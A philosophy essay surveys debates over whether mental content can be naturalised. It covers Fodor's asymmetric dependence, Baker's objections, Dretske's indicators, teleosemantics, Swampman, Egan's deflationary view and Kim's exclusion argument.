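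Suppose a sensor's low and middle voltages both represent apples, and its high voltage represents oranges. Low and middle then count as the same value, so the sensor computes AND. If we move the sensor to a setting where the middle voltage represents oranges, it computes OR instead. The computation depends only on which voltages share a content, so it would be the same if they represented green and red in the same arrangement.

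The fourth premise is the most open to doubt. Content can certainly select a reading, but Shagrir also needs it to be *necessary* for selecting one. He supports this by criticizing the alternatives. He shows that arm movements aren't always enough to select a reading, but not that every function in the wider environment will fail to do so.

In *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Schweizer takes the opposite view, that content makes no difference to how a computational system works, because computation operates on uninterpreted syntax and any formal system has many possible interpretations. He would keep the computational theory of mind and give up the assumption that minds have content in any strong sense. We could still say that a thermostat's switch represents the temperature, as a convenient description. But Schweizer assumes that a system has a definite syntax before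 anyone interprets it. Shagrir's gate puts this in doubt, because we have to decide which voltages are 0s before we have a string of 0s and 1s to interpret.

If Shagrir is right, reductionists face the same kind of circularity they faced over symbol types. For instance, to find the concept *and* in the woman's brain by its conceptual role, we would need to know that some part of her brain takes two truths to a truth and any other pair to a falsehood. On Shagrir's view, we can't know this until we know which of her brain states share a content.

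A causal theory of content could avoid the circle if it applied directly to voltages or firing rates. It might imply that the low and middle voltages both represent apples because apples cause them, and this would settle which computation the system performs. But the theory then couldn't appeal to the system's program, or to anything else about its computation, to explain what its states represent.

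Non-reductive physicalists can accept Shagrir's conclusion. If content depends wholly on the physical facts, including facts about a thinker's surroundings and history, then so does any computation that content selects. Physics would fix which computation the woman's brain performs, but the relevant facts would include some beyond her brain. If Shagrir is right, those who follow Field would again need content to define believing\*, unless they defined its role by causal relations that hold on every reading, such as the one between two high inputs and a high output.

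## Reductive theories of content and Baker's objections

On the simplest causal theory of content, which Fodor calls the crude causal theory, an inner symbol means whatever causes it. *Covariance II* explains that this theory faces a problem because things other than cats sometimes cause the inner word "cat". Similarly, someone who took a cow for a horse would be right, because her thought would mean *horse or cow*. Any other mistake would also count as correct, since we can always add its cause to the content. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or" in the unwanted content.

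The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* tests theories against four kinds of cause, all of which a theory has to keep out of the content of the inner word "dog":

- look-alikes, such as a fox in poor light
- interference with the brain, such as a dose of LSD or a microelectrode
- words and other thoughts, such as the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?"
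- intermediate causes, such as the pattern of light that a dog produces on the retina

Someone who thinks of dogs because of a question about Fido has made no mistake, so the disjunction problem is not limited to cases of error. A reductionist also has to exclude causes like the question from the thought's content, without using words like "means" or "mistakes".

Dogs are an easy case in one respect, because we can see and hear them. Suppose a woman believes that inflation is harmful. Nobody sees inflation, and the main causes of her thoughts about it are prices, headlines and conversation. "Harmful" is evaluative, and it is not obvious which physical property it would pick out. A theory could handle all four kinds of cause for "dog" and still assign no content to much of what people believe.

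Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper began much of the recent work, suggested that only causes that operate in normal conditions count toward content. The number of rings in a stump shows the tree's age only if the weather was normal, because a tree may not add a ring in a very bad year. This excludes LSD and foxes at dusk, but not the retinal pattern, which a dog produces even in perfect light. Fodor objected that even if "dog" means *dog* in good light, we still need a reason for it to mean the same in bad light, when dogs and foxes both cause it. Boghossian's argument about background beliefs is a further reason to doubt that anyone can describe the right conditions in non-intentional terms.

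### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's solution, which he published in *Psychosemantics* and revised in 1990, relies on how a symbol's causal links depend on one another. Foxes cause the inner word "dog" only because dogs do. If dogs didn't cause it, foxes wouldn't either. But dogs would still cause it if foxes looked different and nobody confused them with dogs. The link from foxes therefore depends on the link from dogs, and not the other way round. Fodor calls this *asymmetric dependence*.

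Let "P → S" mean that it is a law that things with property P cause tokens of the symbol S. In the version that Gall takes from Baker, S represents P if:

- (i) P → S, and
- (ii) whenever things that are not P cause S, the link Q → S (where Q is the property through which they cause it) depends asymmetrically on P → S.

Baker spells out the dependence with two questions about possible worlds, where the nearest world is the one that differs least from ours apart from the broken link. In the nearest world where P → S fails, does Q → S fail too? In the nearest world where Q → S fails, does P → S fail too? The dependence is asymmetric if the answers are "yes" and "no". Writing "A □→ B" for "if A were so, B would be so", clause (ii) requires that

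¬(P → S) □→ ¬(Q → S) is true, and ¬(Q → S) □→ ¬(P → S) is false.

Fodor adds that the dependence must hold at a single time, so that breaking the link from P would *immediately* break the others. Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a bell only because they already salivated at food. But that dependence concerns how the link arose, and it would be absurd to conclude from it that salivation means food.

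The account works well for the question about Fido, since the question would not bring the inner word to mind if the word had no connection with dogs. Neither clause contains a semantic term, but it is harder to say whether anything in a brain satisfies the clauses.

### Sally and the robot-cats

In "Has Content Been Naturalized?" (1991), published in *Meaning in Mind* (Loewer and Rey 1991), a volume where Fodor replies to each of his critics, Baker tests the second clause with the case of Sally, a child who hasn't yet learned to talk. Where Sally lives there are as many robot-cats as cats, and though other people can tell them apart, she can't. By chance she has met only robot-cats. Each of them caused an inner token of type F, and nothing else ever has. One day she sees her first cat, and it also causes an F.

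The new token could have any of three contents:

- *Robot-cat*. Sally has mistaken a cat for a robot. This fits her history, since only robots had caused F before.
- *Cat*. She is right this time, but she was wrong every time before, although she had never met a cat.
- *Cat or robot-cat*. She has been right all along.

Clause (ii) counts against *robot-cat*. If robots stopped causing F because the manufacturer changed their appearance, cats would still cause it. If robots stopped causing F because Sally no longer responded to that sort of appearance, cats would stop too, but the dependence would run both ways. In neither case does the link from cats depend asymmetrically on the link from robots. The same reasoning excludes *cat*. The disjunctive content passes, because both animals and robots fall under it and nothing else has caused F.

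The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, from before anyone could chemically distinguish jadeite from nephrite, and argues that even jade would fail, because breaking the link from jade would break the link from jadeite, and vice versa. But on the wording that Baker quotes, clause (ii) applies only to tokens caused by something other than P, and jadeite is jade. The objection works only if the clause also compares a property with its own varieties.

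Fodor chooses the disjunctive content, the natural choice for a theory about laws rather than histories, since a cat would have caused F on any earlier day if Sally had met one. Baker objects that this choice misdescribes what may happen later. Suppose that Sally learns to tell the two apart, remembers one of the robots, and says, "I took that for a cat, and I was wrong." She seems to be correcting an ordinary mistake, but on the disjunctive reading she had nothing to correct, because the thing was a cat or a robot-cat, just as she thought. The disjunction problem was that errors no longer count as errors when we add their causes to the content, and Fodor's theory has apparently done that here.

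Fodor can reply that Sally's concept has changed. Once she can tell robots from cats, a robot causes her inner word only when she mistakes it for a cat, so the word now means *cat*. On this account, she is right that the thing she saw earlier was not a cat, and her only error is to believe that she used to think it was one. She may be remembering some other false belief she had about it, such as that it would want feeding. The reply is plausible for an infant with no public language to keep her meaning constant, but harder to accept for an adult who says that she has *discovered* something about the things she was already thinking of.

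It also has consequences for Twin Earth. If neither link could fail without the other, the Oscars' shared symbol meant *H₂O or XYZ* in 1750, and Putnam was mistaken about what Oscar₁'s thoughts applied to. Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, blames the influence of historical theories of reference for the widespread view that such a result refutes a theory of content. By 1994 Fodor answered differently, according to Brook and Stainton (1997) in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*. He held that Twin Earth cases don't occur in our world or in any with similar laws, so psychologists can ignore them. But jadeite and nephrite are both real, so the claim doesn't hold for them, though it may hold for XYZ and no doubt holds for robot-cats.

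Jesse Prinz responds to the problem of look-alikes by combining Fodor's theory with Dretske's and limiting a concept's content to the sort of thing that first caused it (Artiga 2012). Sally's F would then mean *robot-cat*, and she would be wrong about the cat. This restores the possibility of error, but it doesn't answer Baker's objection, because Sally later says that she took a robot for a cat, while Prinz's theory implies that she took a cat for a robot-cat.

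### Electrodes, retinas and rabbits

Look-alikes are only one of the four kinds of cause. A microelectrode could presumably make the neurons for "dog" fire even in someone in whom dogs never made them fire. Its effect wouldn't depend on dogs, so clause (ii) would fail. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who raised this objection in 1994, point out that if we can induce nearly every brain event in this way, hardly any inner symbol meets Fodor's conditions. Fodor could restrict the clause to causes that operate without interference, but he would then need to define interference. The appeal to normal conditions had failed partly because it lacked such a definition.

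Intermediate causes present a different difficulty, because the link from dogs to the inner word depends on the link from the intermediate cause, and Fodor's theory requires the reverse. Suppose dogs cause the word through a single retinal pattern. If the pattern stopped causing the word, dogs would stop too. But if dogs came to look different, they would no longer cause the word, while the pattern still would. By Fodor's test, the word means the pattern. Real dogs produce many patterns, as well as barks and smells. No one link is then basic, because dogs would still cause the word if any one pattern stopped causing it, and the patterns don't depend on each other. The theory therefore gives the word no content. Fodor might say that dogs are what all these patterns have in common. That seems right, but his second clause is about which links depend on which, not what the causes have in common.

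Several critics have also suspected that Fodor's account is circular. A token of "dog" is a neurochemical event, and on his account foxes can cause it only because dogs can. The obvious explanation for this dependence is that the event means *dog* and foxes look like dogs. Fodor can reply that he stated the dependence without semantic terms and need not explain why it holds. This is a fair defence of a sufficient condition. However, a reduction has to identify what *makes* the symbol mean *dog*, and the dependence can't be what does so if it holds because the symbol already means *dog*.

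Quine raises a further difficulty. Whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear that is still on its head. The two contents differ, but anything causally linked to one is also linked to the other. Brook and Stainton describe how Fodor tried to separate them in 1994 by adding facts about inference. The test is whether a speaker ever accepts "This is a rabbit and the front half of a rabbit." If her words mean what they seem to, she never will, because nothing is both. If they mean *rabbit part* and *part of the front half of a rabbit*, she sometimes will, because an ear is both.

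The test is ingenious, but it goes beyond a purely causal theory of content. It also works only if we already know which of her symbols means "and". A functionalist might identify that symbol by its role in inference, but then the difficulties about conceptual role and about gates that can be read in two ways return.

Fodor allows newspapers, economists and the woman's own theories to help connect inflation with her inner word for it, because on his view they sustain the link without being part of the meaning. But they are intermediate causes, and they behave like the retinal pattern. If statisticians became so careless that inflation no longer affected what newspapers printed, headlines about inflation would still make her think of it. But if she stopped reading and listening to anyone, she might never think of inflation. The headlines therefore seem more basic than inflation. For "harmful",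 the reductionist would also need a law connecting harm as such with an inner symbol, and people who disagree about what is harmful don't seem to share one. The encyclopedia also lists logical and mathematical relations, and terms for things that don't exist, as problems for causal theories.

### Dretske's indicators

Dretske's theory starts with *indication*, the sense in which smoke means fire. Indication can't be mistaken, because if there is no fire, the smoke didn't indicate one. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan quotes Dretske's view that only a system with the power to get things wrong has something close to meaning when it gets them right. Dretske tries to derive this power from learning in *Explaining Behavior* (1988).

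Consider a rat that gets food if it presses a lever when a tone sounds:

1. At the start, some state C of the rat's brain occurs only when the tone sounds, so C indicates the tone.
2. Pressing the lever during C brings food, and pressing it at other times does not.
3. Training therefore changes the rat's brain so that C causes it to press the lever. C acquires this effect because it indicates the tone.
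4. C now has the *function* of indicating the tone, and this gives it the content that the tone is sounding.
5. If a bicycle bell later produces C, C still has that function, so it misrepresents the bell as the tone.

A belief, on this account, is an indicator that learning has recruited to cause movement because of what it indicates.

Fodor had already objected in 1984 to Dretske's earlier version, on which a symbol gets its content during a learning period and can be mistaken only afterwards. Learning seems to have no principled end point. And if the bicycle bell had rung during training, it would have produced C then too, so why say that the rat learned to detect the tone, and not the tone or a bell? We can't answer that the experimenter was teaching it about the tone, because a reductive theory can't appeal to the experimenter's intentions. The abstract of *Naturalizing Semantics* likewise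 concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't make misrepresentation possible.

Dretske has a partial answer. No bell rang during training, so no bell helped change the rat's brain, and it doesn't matter what one *would* have done. The same goes for electrodes and any other cause that was absent at the time. But C also indicated that there was a sound above a certain pitch and that the rat's eardrum was vibrating, and both were true whenever pressing brought food. The history of training explains why C causes the movement, but it doesn't settle which of the things C indicated is its content.

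Baker rejects this theory in *Explaining Attitudes*, and her later exchange with Dretske, which Gall recounts, includes an objection to it. Dretske held that an organism's learning history, rather than the make-up of its neurons, is what makes one of its states the belief that *p*. Baker answers that this begs the question. Before history can show that a state is the belief that *p*, we need to know which state we are talking about, and we have to pick it out other than as "the belief that *p*". (Dretske's wider criticism of practical realism is a separate matter.)

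For the rat, Dretske can meet this demand, because C is whatever state now connects the tone with the lever. Meeting it for people is much harder. The belief that it is raining may lead a woman to take an umbrella, cancel a match or stay in bed, depending on what else she thinks and wants, so no movement identifies the state. The belief that inflation is harmful fits Dretske's model even less well, because she probably acquired it by reading or listening, without any training in which inflation was present and some movement of hers was rewarded. If indicators explain how such beliefs get their content, they must do so through simpler concepts and rules for combining them, which the theory of indicators doesn't supply.

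### What the frog's cells are for

In *teleosemantics*, the function that determines content usually comes from natural selection. Hearts make noise as well as pump blood, but their function is to pump blood because that is why they were selected. Selection is a causal process that involves no intentions, so a reductionist may use it. A state can also keep its function while failing to perform it, as a diseased heart does, which seems to be what a theory of error needs.

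The standard example concerns what certain cells in a frog's visual system represent. The cells fire when something small and dark moves across the frog's view, and the firing makes its tongue shoot out. In a pond the moving thing is usually a fly, but the frog snaps just as readily at a pellet in a laboratory.

| Proposed content | Is a firing at a pellet an error? | Reason in favour |
|---|---|---|
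| A fly | Yes | Flies are what the frog's ancestors usually caught |
| Frog food | Yes | Only food helped the ancestors survive |
| Something small, dark and moving | No | The cells respond to this property |

Fodor argues that natural selection can't determine whether a frog represents flies, food, or small, dark, moving things. In its ancestors' ponds, nearly all the small, dark, moving things were flies and nearly all the flies were food, so frogs that snapped at any one of these also snapped at the others and left the same number of descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with rabbits that freeze when they see a dog. We could explain their survival by their sensitivity to dogs or to dog-look-alikes, and genes for either would have spread. Saying that evolution was "interested" in dogs brings back an intentional notion.

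Defenders reply that *selection for* a property depends on which property made the difference. On this view, the rabbits' state means *dog* and doesn't cover papier-mâché dogs, because only real dogs eat rabbits. But the encyclopedia reports Nicholas Agar's response that if content depends on what made the difference, the rabbits' state should mean *predator* of a certain kind, since it didn't matter that the predators were dogs. By the same reasoning, the frog's state should mean *food* rather than *fly*.

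Ruth Millikan accepts that result. On her view, a signal's content depends on the part of the animal that *uses* it. The frog's tongue and stomach have helped it survive only when the firing coincided with food, so the firing means that food is there. Firing at the pellet is an error, even if nothing in the frog has broken down.

Karen Neander looks instead at the visual cells that *produce* the signal, whose function is to respond to small, dark, moving things. When a frog snaps at a pellet, its visual system is working as it should, so a physiologist would find no malfunction. She therefore takes the signal's content to be the small, dark, moving thing. The signal would misrepresent only if damage or interference made the cells fire at something else, such as a large or stationary object.

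Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers a third way of choosing. He asks which correlation between an inner state and the world most directly explains how a system achieves the outcomes that selection, learning or similar processes have favoured. For the frog, this seems to favour something close to Millikan's answer, because a correlation with dark specks doesn't explain how the frog gets fed unless we add that the specks are edible. But Shea acknowledges, in replying to his reviewers, that Egan finds a pragmatic element in his account that he had not recognised, and that she argues that content explains nothing on this account.

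Teleosemantics does better on the test than its rivals. LSD and electrodes are no problem, because the cells don't have the function of responding to them. Retinal patterns are also less of a problem, because they don't feed the frog. Look-alikes such as the pellet are harder. Each theorist has a principle that gives an answer about the pellet, but the answers conflict, and the frog's physiology and history fit all of them. The choice depends on whether the theorist wants to explain how the frog gets fed or how its eyes work. A reductionist needs a reason to treat one of those explanations as the one that fixes content.

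The theory must account for human concepts as well as for frogs. Natural selection can't have favoured particular neurons because they respond to inflation, and according to the encyclopedia, Fodor doubts that selection acts on such fine details of the brain at all. If it did, we might be born with ideas of skyscrapers and film stars. Millikan answers that a mechanism can have a general function from which its products derive their own functions. For example, selection favoured the mechanism by which honeybees produce dances, so a dance that no bee has performed before can still have the function of directing others to a certain place. Perhaps humans similarly inherited mechanisms for forming concepts, and a concept of inflation is one of their products.

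This is the most promising reductive way to explain such beliefs. But the bee's mechanism has a fixed rule that maps each dance to a direction and distance, and nobody has stated the corresponding rule for human concepts. That rule would have to explain why the woman's concept is of inflation and not of rising prices in the shops she uses. Neander limits her theory largely to perceptual representations, and Shea writes mainly about states below the level of a person's beliefs.

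### Swampman

Davidson's Swampman thought experiment is a well-known objection to theories that rely on history, though he did not offer it as one. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by coincidence the molecules there form an exact physical duplicate of Davidson, who dies at the same moment. The duplicate, Swampman, walks out, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything.

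If inner states get their content from natural selection or learning, Swampman's have no content, because he has no history of either kind. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains that critics use him to object to theories based on either kind of history. If he jumps out of the way of an oncoming car, a teleosemanticist has to deny that he believed a car was coming. Fodor's theory doesn't have this consequence, because it concerns present laws. In 1994 Fodor thought that Swampman's constitution and current surroundings were enough for his states to have content.

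Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts, since he can't recognise friends he has never met. It is easy to agree that he has no thoughts about those friends, just as nobody in a world a few seconds old could have a belief about Julius Caesar. It is harder to deny that he has a thought about a car in front of him when he has just jumped out of its way.

A teleosemanticist can also say that intuitions about accidents that seem impossible shouldn't decide a theory of actual animals. Water is H₂O, however strongly someone feels that a duplicate liquid would be water. This is a reasonable defence of a scientific identity, but the evidence that water is H₂O came from chemistry, and the frog case shows that we have no comparable evidence for one particular link between history and content. Swampman would also learn quickly, so on Dretske's view he might acquire beliefs about cars within days,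 without any noticeable change in how he avoids cars.

A non-reductive physicalist does not have to decide whether Swampman has beliefs, because the dependence thesis requires only that no two physically identical *worlds* differ in what anyone believes. If Swampman lacks beliefs, content depends partly on physical history, as broad content already does, and if he has them, it depends less on history.

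### Egan's deflationary view

Frances Egan responds by giving up the search for a relation that makes a state represent something. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she says that on the usual view, inner states have their content essentially, they can misrepresent, and some privileged natural relation determines what they represent. She thinks cognitive scientists neither have nor need such a relation.

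They do have mathematics. A physical system adds if we can map its states onto numbers so that going into the states for *n* and *m* always causes it to go into the state for *n* + *m*. In David Marr's theory of early vision, a filter takes in light intensities across the retinal image and computes how fast they change. In Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of reaching, the brain finds the path from hand to target by subtracting one vector from another. A sailor who knew the distance and direction from his home port to both his ship and a buried treasure could use the same calculation to plot his course to the treasure.

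Egan calls these numbers and vectors *mathematical content*. They describe the system's causal organisation, whatever its environment. Marr's filter would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently, though it might not help anyone see. To explain why it helps *us* see, the theorist adds facts about our surroundings, such as that sharp changes in intensity usually occur at the edges of objects. People say that a state "represents an edge" only after these facts are added. In Egan's view this everyday content is a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the theory with the ability it was meant to explain.

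Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) extends the view from computational theories to perception and everyday psychology. She summarises it in three claims in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. First, calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose a special relation between it and what it is about. Second, content is not essential to the state, so a state of the same kind could have had another content or none. Third, people always attribute content for some practical purpose.

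She applies this to the frog in a comment on the same page. A theorist may say that the frog's state means *fly* when studying the frog's place in its habitat, *food* when explaining its survival, and *small dark moving thing* when explaining how its prey-catching mechanism works. None of these is more truly the state's content than the others. Noam Chomsky had gone further, denying that there is any meaningful question about the content of a frog's "representation of" a fly. Egan objects that without content we would lose the link with what the theory explains, since we use intentional terms to describe abilities such as seeing where something is.

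Egan therefore in effect denies that the disjunction problem needs a solution. We can sort the frog's snaps into successes and mistakes once we have chosen a gloss, and snapping at a pellet is a mistake on two of the three glosses. Reductionists wanted a fact about the frog to determine which gloss is correct.

Critics have questioned whether the mechanism and the gloss can be separated this neatly. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, accept that Egan is a realist about the physical states that carry content, known as *vehicles*, but point out that neuroscientists find these by first deciding what they represent. An experimenter looks for neural activity that correlates with a cue or a feature of a stimulus, and takes that cue or feature to be the content. In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that the experimenter has to look for such a variable.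 She can agree to this and keep the distinction, because finding that some activity correlates with edges doesn't require anyone to hold that it is *about* edges. But many kinds of activity correlate with edges to some degree, and if the experimenter can decide which to count as one vehicle only by assuming a content, the objection stands.

Shagrir has a related worry. If causal facts don't always settle whether a gate computes AND or OR, the mathematical content is also open to choice. Egan's theory may then lose the realism that was supposed to distinguish it from the view that representation is a useful fiction.

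*Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues that content meets Egan's own criteria for explanatory relevance in some parts of cognitive neuroscience. If this is right, her third claim is too strong. But it wouldn't help a reductionist much, because a neuroscientist can explain something by citing what a state represents without knowing what makes it represent that. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, treats Egan's book as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. The recent exchanges leave open whether such an alternative is possible.

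Neander argues in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* that, when pressed, pragmatist views of content fall back into dualism, eliminativism or the search for a natural relation. The difficulty is easy to see in the theorist's own case. She chooses a gloss because of what she wants to explain, and wanting to explain something is itself a state with content. If that content is also just a gloss, it depends on someone's further purposes. Egan can reply that she is describing a practice, not trying to build content out of things without it. But then her view can't take the place of a reduction. It isn't non-reductive physicalism either, since a realist about belief thinks there is a fact about what the theorist wants, whether or not it is useful to anyone to say so.

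Egan has less trouble than the others with the belief that inflation is harmful. In her *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, she describes everyday psychology as a framework for attributing causes to behaviour, in which logical and semantic relations among our *sentences* model the causal processes in a person. We say that the woman believes that inflation is harmful because that sentence, together with others, helps us predict what she will do and judge whether it makes sense. Nothing in her brain has to stand in a special relation to inflation or to harm. But the model works only because we already understand the sentence, and Egan doesn't try to explain in non-semantic terms what makes the sentence about inflation.

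## Belief as a state of the person, and how content explains action

When the woman takes her umbrella because she believes it is raining, what she believes seems to matter, since she would have left the umbrella at home if she had believed it was dry. Yet her arm moves because signals from her brain make its muscles contract, and a physiologist could trace these signals without mentioning rain or belief. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mental Causation* gives the example of someone who wants cake and reaches for a slice. Muscle contractions and neural firings can in principle explain the whole movement, so it is not clear what the desire contributes.

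### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim turned this puzzle into an argument against non-reductive physicalism. For the woman with the umbrella, it runs as follows:

1. *Mental causation*: her believing that it is raining causes her arm to move.
2. *Closure*: if a physical event has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause.
3. So some physical state, P, is sufficient for the movement.
4. *Irreducibility*: believing that it is raining is not the same property as being in P.
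5. *Exclusion*: if one cause is sufficient for an event, nothing distinct from it also causes that event, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two assassins' bullets hit the victim at once.
6. Ordinary actions are not cases of overdetermination.
7. So her believing that it is raining does not cause her arm to move.

The last line contradicts the first. Kim recommends giving up the fourth premise. A physicalist who instead gives up the first premise accepts *epiphenomenalism*, the view that beliefs accompany actions without causing them. According to *New Hope for Non-Reductive Physicalism*, Kim considers the non-reductive position unstable because its defenders cannot keep both physicalism and the autonomy of the mental.

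The fourth premise is weaker than the irreducibility thesis about content, since it denies only that two properties are identical. Fodor, a reductionist about content, accepted it too, so Kim's argument, if it succeeds, also threatens some reductionists. Even a complete theory of what makes a state about rain would not solve the problem unless it also identified the belief with something that moves muscles.

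Broad content creates a further problem, which doesn't depend on the exclusion premise. *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought* (Figdor 2008) sets out a widely accepted argument that what we believe has no effects. The first premise is that the content of ordinary beliefs doesn't supervene on intrinsic physical properties, which are those a thing could have whatever its surroundings. The second is that only intrinsic physical properties, and properties that supervene on them, can have effects. The two Oscars seem to confirm the conclusion, because they reach for their glasses in exactly the same way.

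Figdor replies that the argument assumes all the brain's structural properties are intrinsic, and that we have no good scientific reason to assume this. If some neural structures belong to their types partly because of the thinker's environment, content could supervene on those structures. She concludes only that content could have effects in a mind that works like a computer, and she leaves open whether properties that supervene on others can be causes at all.

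### Non-reductive replies to Kim

A non-reductive physicalist can start by rejecting the comparison with the assassins, who act independently, so it is a coincidence when their bullets arrive together. The dependence thesis implies that the physical facts guarantee the woman's belief, so there is no coincidence to explain. Kim could grant this and still ask what the belief contributes if P is already enough.

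A more ambitious reply changes the account of causation. Kroedel (2019), in *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, relies on the principle that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In the possible worlds most like ours where the woman does not believe that it is raining, presumably she hasn't noticed the rain and leaves the umbrella behind. Her belief was therefore a cause of her taking it. P may have been a cause as well, since the principle allows an event to have more than one. Kroedel thinks that this reasoning is straightforward if non-reductive physicalism is true, and that even a dualist can use a version of it.

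Kim's defender might answer that if P had occurred *without* the belief, her arm would still have moved. Whether this matters depends on what P includes. If P includes everything on which her belief depends, such as her surroundings and history, then P could not occur without the belief. On the account of counterfactuals that Kroedel adopts, "if A were so, B would be so" is trivially true when A is impossible, so the answer would show nothing. If P is only a state of her brain, it could occur without the belief, as it would on Twin Earth, and her arm would still have moved.

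So the counterfactual reply works better for some contrasts than for others. It explains why it matters that the woman believed it was raining rather than dry, which is usually what we want to know when we ask why she took an umbrella, but it doesn't explain why it matters that her belief was about H₂O rather than XYZ.

The principle also implies that there are many causes. Kroedel accepts that it applies to other higher-level properties that might seem problematic, and describes these as causes with little explanatory relevance. A defender of content then has to show that content is more relevant than they are. Counterfactual dependence can't show this by itself, since effects depend counterfactually on those other properties too.

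Other non-reductive physicalists rely on realisation. On one popular account, one property realises another when its causal powers include all of the other's. The neural state that realises the woman's belief can make her take an umbrella, and it can also use up oxygen and show up on a scan. The belief has only some of these powers, so its effects are among the neural state's effects, and the two states don't compete to cause them. But realisation must involve more than shared powers. Being red and round includes all the powers of being red, yet it doesn't realise redness in the way that a thermostat switch can realise a role. The account also requires an inner state with all the belief's powers, and someone who thinks that beliefs belong to the whole person has no reason to expect one.

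If physical causes exclude mental ones, they may exclude many other causes too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* considers whether the problem extends to geology, biology, economics and sociology. An argument implying that rivers never carve valleys would have a false premise. Kim can answer that a river is just its particles in a certain arrangement, so the river and its particles do not compete as causes. Holubenko (2024), in *The Causal Exclusion Argument and its Critique in Debates on Reductionism*, examines a related objection by Ned Block, who questions whether physics has a bottom level. If it doesn't, and causes at each level exclude those at the level above, nothing causes anything. Block nonetheless admits that Kim has raised serious difficulties for non-reductive materialists.

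### Baker on the three arguments for the Standard View

Kim's opponents mostly share his assumption that a belief needs a physical state inside the believer to have effects. Baker questions this assumption, which is part of what she calls the Standard View. Gall sets out three arguments that Baker identifies for that view.

The *argument from metaphysics* is that beliefs must be either immaterial or brain states, and since they are not immaterial, they are brain states. Baker accepts that beliefs are not immaterial but denies that these are the only options. In *Explaining Attitudes*, she compares beliefs to states of health. Health is a state of the whole person, not of a soul or of an organ such as the liver or heart. The comparison is enough to defeat the argument, but it does less to support Baker's own view, because doctors explain a person's health by the condition of her organs, and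 someone might similarly explain what a person believes by the condition of her brain.

The *argument from science* is that scientists have confirmed the conception of beliefs as brain states, and that whatever conception science confirms is correct. Baker denies the first premise. She conjectures that no neurophysiological or psychological theory will ever identify separate brain states for the belief that following orders is a *slightly* mitigating factor in soldiers' misconduct and the belief that it is a *substantially* mitigating factor. Even if neuroscientists found a correlation between a brain state and one of these beliefs, it would not follow that the state was the belief. Better instruments might prove her conjecture wrong, but the argument requires that scientists have already confirmed the conception, and they have not done so for beliefs this specific.

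Baker also uses portraits to argue against the broader claim that we can know reality only through science. If the claim is true, some science has to tell us about portraits. One possibility is that being a portrait is a scientific kind, which Baker thinks unlikely. The other is that physicists study portraits as physical objects. But physicists could also study people who have been called witches as physical objects, and that wouldn't show that there are witches. Science itself also depends on hypotheses and honest experiments, and no science has a theory of what makes something a hypothesis.

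Fodor could reply that portraits have psychological effects, since a portrait of the Queen makes people think of the Queen. Gall answers that the rings in a sawn tree trunk might do the same without being a portrait of anyone. To distinguish the portrait from the rings, we need to know what the artist intended, so the example depends on propositional attitudes and gives no independent reason to think that they are brain states.

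Baker considers the third argument, the *argument from causal explanation*, the most compelling to defenders of the Standard View:

1. Unless beliefs were brain states, they could not causally explain behaviour.
2. Beliefs can causally explain behaviour.
3. So beliefs are brain states.

Baker accepts the second premise and rejects the first, which she calls the brain-explain thesis. She thinks beliefs explain behaviour because they support counterfactuals about the person. *How beliefs explain* (Baker, 1995) adds that even if beliefs *were* brain states, that would not be why they explain behaviour. The coins in someone's pocket are pieces of metal, but we don't explain why that person can afford lunch by describing the metal. This point doesn't refute the first premise, because a belief might have to be a brain state to have effects, even if we don't cite that fact when we explain them.

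### Clyde and the refrigerator

On Baker's alternative, *practical realism*, believing that *p* consists in the truth of certain counterfactuals about what a person would do, say and think in various circumstances. Baker describes this as a global state of the person and an irreducible fact about her. On this view, "belief" is only a noun formed from "believes that", and there is no object that is the belief, just as someone can have a limp without there being an object that is the limp.

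In Baker's example, Clyde goes to the refrigerator because he believes that there is beer in it. Counterfactuals like these are true of him:

- If he wanted a beer, he would go to the refrigerator.
- If a guest asked where the beer was, he would say it was in the refrigerator.
- If he opened the door and found only milk, he would be surprised.

Only the first comes from Baker, but the others are of the kind she has in mind. Each holds, other things being equal. Clyde would not go to the refrigerator if he had a broken leg, and he might lie to the guest if only one bottle were left.

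*How beliefs explain* proposes a test for a common kind of causal explanation, which Baker argues that explanations by belief easily pass. She gives the conditions for Clyde's case in her 2001 replies, which Gall quotes. His belief that there is beer in the refrigerator explains his going there when:

- (a) his going there manifests a disposition that is one of a set constituting that belief, and
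- (b) other things being equal, he would not have gone if he had not had a set of dispositions constituting that belief.

The relevant disposition in (a) is to go to the refrigerator if he wants a beer. Suppose he goes there for milk instead. He still has this disposition, but he isn't manifesting it, so (a) isn't met. Condition (b) isn't met either, because he would have gone for the milk whatever he believed about beer. The conditions correctly imply that his belief about beer doesn't explain this trip.

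The word "a" in Baker's second condition allows different sets of dispositions to constitute the same belief. Clyde and his secretive brother can both believe that there is beer in the refrigerator even though only Clyde would tell a guest about it.

The second condition is less plausible as a necessary condition. Suppose Clyde goes to the refrigerator for a beer, but would have gone there for lemonade if he had thought the beer was finished. His belief that there was beer still explains why he went, although he would have gone without it. Baker could say that other things are not equal in this case, or treat her conditions as sufficient only.

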